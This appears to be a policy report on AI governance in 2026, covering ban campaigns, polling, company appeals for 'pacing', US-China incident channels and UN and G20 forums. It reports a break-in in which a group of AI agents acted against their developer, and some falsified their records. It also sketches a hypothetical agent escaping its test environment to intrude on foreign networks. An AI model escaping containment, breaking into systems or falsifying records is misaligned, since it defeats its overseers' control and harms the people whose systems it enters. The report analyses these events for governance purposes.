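ControlAI, a campaign group founded in Britain, meets legislators individually and asks them to support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had publicly done so, though some may have already held that view, and most backbenchers do not negotiate treaties. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the company leaders who warn of disaster are right. The campaign may have influenced him, but so may Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in or the company leaders.

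Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, thinks waiting for another accident is a mistake. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to ban superintelligence now. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has also called for a ban.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, sets out its main terms:

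- It would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- It would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.
- Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

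Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will lead that Congress, so Sanders and Casar could try again, though the president could veto the bill. The phrase "exceeds human cognitive ability" would also need a tighter definition, because current models already outperform people at many tasks. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so a government that fears being the only one to restrain itself would want a matching commitment from Beijing.

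Polls suggest that many voters would accept slower AI development. The Future of Life Institute commissioned one in the United States, and ControlAI commissioned one in Britain from the polling firm YouGov. Gallup, the Pew Research Center and Ipsos have asked broader questions about AI.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64%: not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never. 5%: quickly and without regulation |
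| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Ban the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Pew, 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | Median: 34% more concerned, 16% more excited. US: 50% more concerned |
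| Ipsos, 2024 | Adults in 32 countries | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | China: 83% agree. US: 39% agree |

The polls by campaigners deserve some caution, since few people will object to making something "safe and controllable" when the question mentions no drawback. Gallup mentioned slower development in its question, and support for rules was still very high. But the question covered data security as well as safety, and Gallup didn't ask people to accept losing a lead to China. None of the pollsters asked whether people would accept a limit on their own country if its rival accepted the same one. All five polls were taken before the events of 2026.

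The Chinese figure is even weaker evidence about attitudes to limits. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the population as a whole. Someone who likes AI products may also favour a treaty on superintelligence. Still, the result suggests that Chinese leaders face less public anxiety about AI than American leaders do.

Even a large majority in favor of limits has little effect if voters care more about other things. The movement for a nuclear freeze drew as many as a million people to a demonstration in New York in June 1982, and the United States opened talks with the Soviet Union on reducing long-range missiles the same month. President Reagan had announced the plan for the talks in May, and historians disagree about how much the movement influenced him. No comparable movement on AI has yet formed in the United States.

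### Wargames and briefings

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a wargame about AI, held over four years. Players act as governments and companies and respond to events as the technology advances. Races between players were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game.

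The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. The exercises helped the group think through how people in power might behave. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the United States keeps racing and one in which it slows down.

Such games can reveal options and mistakes that a written analysis misses, but they are poor evidence about how dangerous AI is, because the designers decide how easily control can be lost. The facilitators' observations also do not establish whether players changed their minds. To find out, researchers would have to question officials before and after a game, compare them with officials who had only read a briefing, and ask again some months later.

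The best-known case from the nuclear era is an anecdote about Ronald Reagan. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of missiles. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted such a deal, and nobody can separate the film's effect from his influence.

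It is also unclear whether private briefings make a government more willing to accept limits. Three American researchers visited China about two weeks before the summit in May 2026 to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) reports that they found a basis for structured dialogue between the two countries. The two presidents agreed to start one, but both governments were also worrying about Mythos at the time.

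### Companies that ask for limits

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that they turned to the government because no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

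The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the effort as a company, in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Support was uneven, and of the 1,134 signatories on a copy of the list saved on the day of publication, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

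In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI is increasingly speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident showed how a group of agents can act together against its developer's wishes. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. His plan calls for outside evaluators inside each company, common standards and limits on the pace of development in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He says an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to make models safer.

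In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would also keep the export controls that deny China advanced chips. That makes his offer less attractive to Beijing, which would have to accept a slower pace while remaining behind. As in the race game, restraint can be the worse choice for a government that gets too small a share of the gains.

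On 23 September Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Borenstein and Peltz report that Britain welcomed the warnings and the United States opposed new global governance. The appeal therefore did not persuade the government whose consent matters most for those companies.

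The companies have been more willing to accept principles. On 4 December King Charles presented the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting at his Scottish estate in September. Developers including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped to write them. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) summarises the main principles: AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits should be shared fairly, and humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. LaCasse calls the companies signatories, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, says the document lists no signatories and has no means of enforcement.

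The principles are more relevant to the long-run future of intelligence than to the race. At the launch, Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, said developers should build AI as a tool for science and human progress, not as a "fully autonomous, or conscious entity". Few heads of AI companies have taken such a clear public position on which kinds of minds should exist. But the principles are voluntary, so they give a government no assurance that a rival's developers, or even its own, will follow them.

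Many people suspect that companies ask for rules that suit them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are effective only because the law requires them. Evaluators who sit beside much better-paid engineers would also be tempted to seek jobs at the company they are supposed to check.

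He is right about enforcement, since Anthropic could withdraw a voluntary commitment whenever it became inconvenient. But a rule can benefit a company and still make the public safer. Officials can learn more from what a company is willing to give up. A company that asks for a law it cannot escape, with penalties for its own models, gives stronger evidence of concern than one that signs a statement. Amodei does ask for legislation in his November essay, including audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also notes that a White House accord has recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, which is the clearest sign so far that a company's proposal has influenced American policy.

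### What anyone has measured

The best measured effect of warnings about AI catastrophe is on the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in all. People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe, and no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments did not test whether the worry lasted or whether it influenced any politician.

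Dated records show what governments did after incidents. There is strong evidence that Chernobyl led to the 1986 convention. The Hugging Face incident plausibly influenced American policy, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the earlier alarm over Mythos. Campaigners can count the legislators who sign, but not how many of them would have stayed silent without the campaign. The claims for wargames, private briefings and company appeals rest mostly on anecdotes, often from the organisers. No published study has asked American and Chinese officials, before and after any of these events, which limits they would accept if the other side accepted them too.

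## What have the United States and China agreed, and what could come next?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had put only three points about AI in writing: people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the two governments will hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and they will set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The channel does not seem to be working yet. Leaders and officials from both countries have claimed more in speeches and interviews.

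### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions, above all the export controls that have kept the most advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022. The two sides issued separate statements and set no date for another meeting.

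The two governments never held a second round of talks. Washington wanted to discuss the dangers of AI but refused to bargain over chips, and Beijing probably saw little reason to discuss them with a country that was trying to hold it back. The delegations were also badly matched, since the Americans brought technology specialists and the Chinese sent mostly diplomats. By the autumn, Biden's presidency was nearly over.

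At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' accounts. This one-sentence agreement is narrow enough to be meaningful, since it reserves a specific decision for people. But it does not define human control, and neither country can check whether the other has it. The agreement would be met even if a president had only a few minutes to react to a false warning from an AI system.

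### The September agreement

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, despite tense relations. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese companies over satellite imagery and Iranian oil, and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

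The first exchange took place in New York in September, when China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI during the eighth round of their trade talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that Bessent wanted a hotline and a common view of the main risks, including AI agents that get out of control.

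Leaving AI to trade negotiators has advantages, because they are senior and already meet often. But neither man runs an agency that tests models or investigates cyberattacks, and if the trade talks break down, the AI dialogue could end too.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House wording. The Chinese wording below comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

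| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "SI", for super intelligence | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The countries "agreed to establish" one | The sides "agree to establish" one |

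The differences are slight. "By November" allows an earlier meeting, and the Chinese wording implies that the two countries still have to create the dialogue, though both versions call the November meeting the "next" exchange. More importantly, neither version defines an incident, requires anyone to report one or limits what either country may build. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give.

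The Chinese ministry also says that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The ministry does not mention AI in that line, but the memorandum could matter if an AI error ever sent one country's forces toward the other's.

The White House soon made clear that it wanted to keep the dialogue limited. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

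### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the November talks to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

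Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. It is unclear whether the two governments also held a separate session of the dialogue. There seems to be no public list of participants, agenda or result for one, so the governments may be counting the presidents' conversation as the November exchange.

The clearest written record is a remark by Xi. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to increase contacts and coordination, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. The remark does not show that Trump agreed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. That plan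 could include AI.

The bigger claims were made in spoken remarks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said, without defining the term, that they had discussed superintelligence. Trump warned the same day that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

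Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement both as "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would violate the first, broader version but might be allowed under the second. Neither version appears in a written statement from either government, and neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

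Even the broad version might not prevent much. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN story about an American operation in the spring. An intelligence analyst used a chatbot, which produced a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If CNN's account is right, people were involved at every stage, and the operation still nearly went ahead before one of them checked the evidence. A useful rule would therefore specify what a person must check before approving an attack and how much time they must have to do it.

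### Hotlines that worked and calls that nobody answered

An incident channel can fail even when the equipment works, as the history of military hotlines shows.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Washington. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened that August. It carried written messages by teletype rather than voice, which gave each side time to translate and think. Each government promised to keep its end running continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, and operators tested the line every hour.

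The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft toward it. Soviet commanders could see American warplanes heading toward a war zone, so Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying.

American and Soviet warships also often shadowed each other at close range, and some collided. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the two governments banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. They also agreed to use common signals, give several days' notice of dangerous exercises, and hold yearly meetings where naval officers would review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy. Serious incidents became less common, and the agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. Both navies had a practical interest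 in it because their own sailors were at risk and because it let officers settle complaints without a public quarrel.

The United States and China have had less success. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and for hours American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart.

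One common explanation for China's silence on crisis channels is that its officers need political approval before they can say anything. Beijing has also used silence as a protest, cancelling several sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Some Chinese analysts compare crisis channels to seat belts for a speeding driver, because they make it safer for American forces to operate close to China, which China wants them to stop doing.

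That last objection should apply less to AI incidents. China gains nothing from leaving a runaway American AI agent in its networks unexplained, and it might one day need the same help from the United States. The problem of authority still applies fully, so whoever answers an AI alert at night must be allowed to reply without waiting for a political decision.

### Designing an AI incident channel

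The governments would first have to decide what counts as an incident. American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan. Huxiu points out that if each government decides for itself what a serious threat is, each can decide that it has nothing to report. Reporting every incident would not work either, because there are too many. The same commentary cites CLTR, a British research organisation, which counted 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day.

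Triggers that both sides can recognise would leave less to judgement. The two countries could require an alert when an AI agent enters computer systems in the other country without permission, when a developer cannot shut down an AI system that has reached the internet, or when somebody steals the parameters of a frontier model.

It is also unclear who should report an incident. According to EconoTimes, Bessent has said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. That covers an agent running inside OpenAI or Alibaba, but not a criminal in a third country who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on rented American servers. In such cases, whichever government learns of the incident would have to report it.

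Governments often learn about incidents late. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in thirteen days after starting the test that led to it. The United States could not credibly promise to alert China within an hour if American companies could wait two weeks before telling their own government. It would first need a domestic reporting rule, and China would need one for its own companies.

Speed matters more than completeness in the first alert, because an agent can attack many systems while officials are agreeing on a full account. The alert might contain only the time, the network addresses involved, what the agent is trying to do and how to block it. Technical staff could send the rest over the following days. Each government could withhold model parameters, training methods, users' private data and intelligence sources, because the other side needs none of these to stop an attack.

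Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests that people close to the Chinese negotiators have similar ideas. The social media account, which is linked to China's state television, argues that the two governments must settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens when one side fails to report. Neither government has said publicly what should happen in that last case. A modest penalty would be to give the other side the right to demand a meeting and a written explanation.

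### A break-in, hour by hour

Suppose an American company's agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese cloud provider that stores hospital records. The times below are illustrative.

- **At the start**, Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American addresses. They cannot tell whether it comes from a spy agency, criminals or runaway software.
- **Within an hour**, the Chinese duty desk sends the addresses to the American desk and asks whether it knows anything. The American desk confirms that it has received the message.
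- **Within three hours**, the American desk finds the company through the owner of the servers. It replies that the intruder is an AI agent, that no government agency is directing it, and that the company is shutting it down.
- **Within a day**, the company lists every Chinese system that the agent entered and every password it obtained. The Chinese provider checks the list against its own records.
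- **Within a month**, specialists from both countries go through the case, much as naval officers did after 1972.

Without the channel, the Chinese government would spend those first hours guessing, and it might strike back at American networks. The channel gives it an explanation it can test. This becomes more believable if the intrusion stops when the Americans say it will and the list matches what Chinese engineers find.

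The agent may have got in through an undisclosed software flaw. China needs the details to repair its systems, but American intelligence agencies may be using the same flaw for spying and want to keep it secret. The two governments could agree in advance to disclose any flaw that a runaway system has used, though each would give up flaws it could otherwise use for spying.

A government could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The channel cannot rule this out, and records may not show whether an attack was deliberate, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face case had falsified parts of theirs. But the excuse would become less believable each time a government used it. If a country reported three accidents in a year, all in its rival's military networks, the rival would not believe a fourth report.

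The two desks could practise with invented incidents. A drill would show within a day whether anybody answers, and neither side would have to reveal secrets.

### What could follow

Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices is the most likely next step, because officials in both governments already talk about it. Yuyuan Tantian would begin by defining which dangers count as major and which behaviour shows a serious loss of control. Unofficial meetings of experts could draft these definitions. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be more ambitious, because it would affect how companies work as well as what officials tell each other.

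The two countries could also announce certain AI tests in advance. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch and impact areas, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. A similar agreement on AI could cover tests that give large numbers of agents access to the live internet. It would be harder to enforce because satellites and radar can detect a missile launch but not a software test.

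Joint monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks has a precedent from 2015. Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, would respond to each other's requests for help with cybercrime, and would set up a hotline. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, though the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Both governments also carry out cyber operations, so each might be asked to help trace its own agents. Starting with criminal groups, which neither government wants to protect, would avoid some of this problem.

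The two countries also share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. In 2004 both joined a unanimous UN Security Council vote requiring states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from such groups. For closed models, the equivalent is better protection against theft. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after publication, and the best ones are Chinese. A common rule against publishing dangerous models would therefore restrict Chinese developers more than the leading American ones, which mostly keep their best models closed. Beijing would probably want something in return for agreeing.

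An American state might move first. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could build trust and test arrangements before the federal government acts. Many of the main developers are based there, but the state cannot make treaties or speak for American intelligence agencies, so it could do more about safety practices than about the incident channel.

### Chips, copying and buying time

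The United States tightened its export controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. AsiaOne reported that the new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, and that Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. China had already complained on 6 November about recent American economic restrictions, according to CCTV News' *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute was still unresolved after the presidents met.

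To Beijing, the United States appears to be asking for help in managing a technology that it is also trying to deny China. American officials see no contradiction, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This disagreement helped to end the Geneva talks.

Export controls have not ended the new talks. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip controls were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu, and Xi still discussed AI with Trump three days after the latest restrictions. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies likewise restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout the years when Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline and on incidents at sea. Export controls are therefore unlikely to rule out an incident channel. They would be much harder to set aside in talks on limiting compute, because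 chips would be the subject of the negotiation. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations in any case.

The dispute over copied models is more of a threat to the exchange of safety practices. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. China's negotiators still came to New York, but American companies that believe their rivals are copying them will be reluctant to explain how their safeguards work.

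Trump is an obstacle to anything resembling regulation. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. He may still accept an incident channel, since it slows nobody down. But the channel depends on companies telling the government about incidents, and the White House has so far preferred to leave such matters to voluntary commitments.

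Some critics fear that a rival will use talks to buy time, as the Soviet Union did during negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed with a large series of tests that it had prepared during the talks, and the Americans had lost time because they had stopped testing. In 2026 neither the United States nor China has stopped anything, and the United States has kept tightening its controls, so China has gained little time from the dialogue. The objection would become serious if Washington delayed new safeguards or chip restrictions to protect the talks, or if Beijing delayed its own rules for the same reason.

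Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could name the officials who will answer an alert and set a date for the first drill, and neither would have to accept any limit on AI to do it.

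## What can the UN, the G20 and smaller powers do?

The United States will hand the chair of the G20 to Britain at the Miami summit. The G20 consists of nineteen large economies, the European Union and the African Union. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the position to get an international agreement on AI safety. Such an agreement would do little to slow frontier AI unless the United States and China accepted it. But other governments can write definitions, test models and influence who gets chips and customers.

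Several forums already deal with the subject. Most details in the table come from *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The last column is a judgement about what each forum could achieve.

| Forum | Members | Mandate | Main output so far | Plausible by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all regions | Assess evidence, for three years | First report, July 2026 | Shared facts that rival governments both cite |
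| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discuss AI governance, with one more session so far | Geneva session, July 2026 | Regular sessions and more help for poorer countries |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Set by each host | Declarations and company pledges | Public checks on whether companies kept their pledges |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Agree statements by consensus | Carolina Principles, September 2026 | A common form for reporting incidents |
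| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Agree statements by consensus | Voluntary reporting by AI companies | Common tests among allies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, led by China | Development and technical cooperation | Founding agreement, July 2026 | Training and standards for its members |

### The UN's panel and its dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where states can discuss it. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, chair the panel. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The UN can therefore study AI without American consent, though it cannot make American companies share what they know.

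In its first report, the panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. At that rate, agents would be able to handle tasks three to eight times as large by the next annual report. The panel acknowledged a related problem, that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. It can also issue warnings between reports, as it did in September, when it said safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

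The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the panel's evidence. That probably makes the findings easier for both the US and China to use, but governments must then decide what to do themselves. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and states adopted a framework convention on climate change two years later, but global emissions kept rising for decades. Bengio also chairs the separate International AI Safety Report, which covers many of the same risks.

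The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. A government with no AI laboratories has reason to care more about access than about rules for laboratories elsewhere. Rich countries could offer it training and computing time in return for support on safety.

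The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who talked about AI adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some experts saw the session as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN will have a new secretary-general by then, and members will have to decide whether to continue the sessions.

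### What leaders asked for in September

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls, but Trump rejected any global scheme. Hours later Burnham promised to seek a single set of global principles and standards through the G20 (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*).

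Guterres had also warned against weapons that choose their own targets. In November, governments agreed to start drafting international rules on these weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether they will be binding. Governments had already been discussing the subject for 13 years, so the agreement was only partly due to the September speeches.

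There is no sign that the 22-country declaration has led to negotiations on frontier AI. Finland and Norway can show that campaigners are not the only ones concerned, but neither hosts a company that would have to slow down.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 25 other countries and the EU joined it in signing a declaration on the opportunities and risks of AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Senior Chinese officials later praised the meeting and called for measures to prevent loss of human control. The summit is the best evidence that Britain can get the United States and China to sign a text about dangerous AI, though the declaration required nothing specific of them.

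At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more precise promise. They would publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no government can enforce the promise.

The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on speeding up AI. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, little appetite remained for significant regulation. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. At the New Delhi summit a year later, India emphasised development and sharing the benefits of AI. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration.

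A host can attract signatures by choosing an easier subject, and the summit series has no permanent secretariat to follow up on earlier promises. Switzerland, which plans to hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could ask each company to show what it has done to meet its Seoul commitments, then publish the answers. This would not require a new agreement between governments.

### What the G20 agreed in North Carolina

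The G20's technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026 and endorsed an American text on AI and other new technologies. The text is non-binding, but The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) described the unanimous vote as a win for the Trump administration and Silicon Valley.

In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), G20 ministers aim to apply each sector's existing rules and write new ones only where there are gaps. They also want governments to consider what people lose when the adoption of a technology is delayed. Under the principles, members should develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" while taking part in international discussions. A longer statement that the ministers issued at the same meeting covers subjects from public services to supply chains but does not mention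 AI incidents or loss of control.

The official text of the G20 principles allows new rules for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". An AI agent that breaks into computers in several countries without anyone's instruction is a good candidate for such rules. The ministers also support international standards that specify results rather than methods. The text does not call for avoiding new regulatory bodies, although The Star and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* both presented it that way.

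Britain therefore has something to build on. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the meeting that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. A rule on reporting incidents would arguably meet that standard now that Hugging Face has been broken into.

MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reported that China accepted the ministers' statement on innovation but only part of a separate statement from finance ministers. China objected to wording on trade imbalances and debt. It appears willing to sign G20 texts on AI as long as they are not aimed at its economy.

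### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Burnham came to AI late. Shortly before he took office in July, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. The Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising a Politico analysis, says Burnham admitted he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister.

By the end of November he was warning of a "dangerous tipping point". A cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits, and the government suspected the attackers had used AI. The AI Security Institute had also written to him about the prospect of AI systems building their successors with little human involvement. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its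 developers want.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four guardrails of the Manchester Compact, which Burnham proposed on 30 November. The guardrails are broad, so the table adds a rule that could put each into practice. The objections are inferences from positions the two governments have taken elsewhere.

| Guardrail | A possible rule | Likely American objection | Likely Chinese objection |
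|---|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Developers show that they can monitor a system and shut it down | A global rule would slow American companies | Nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model |
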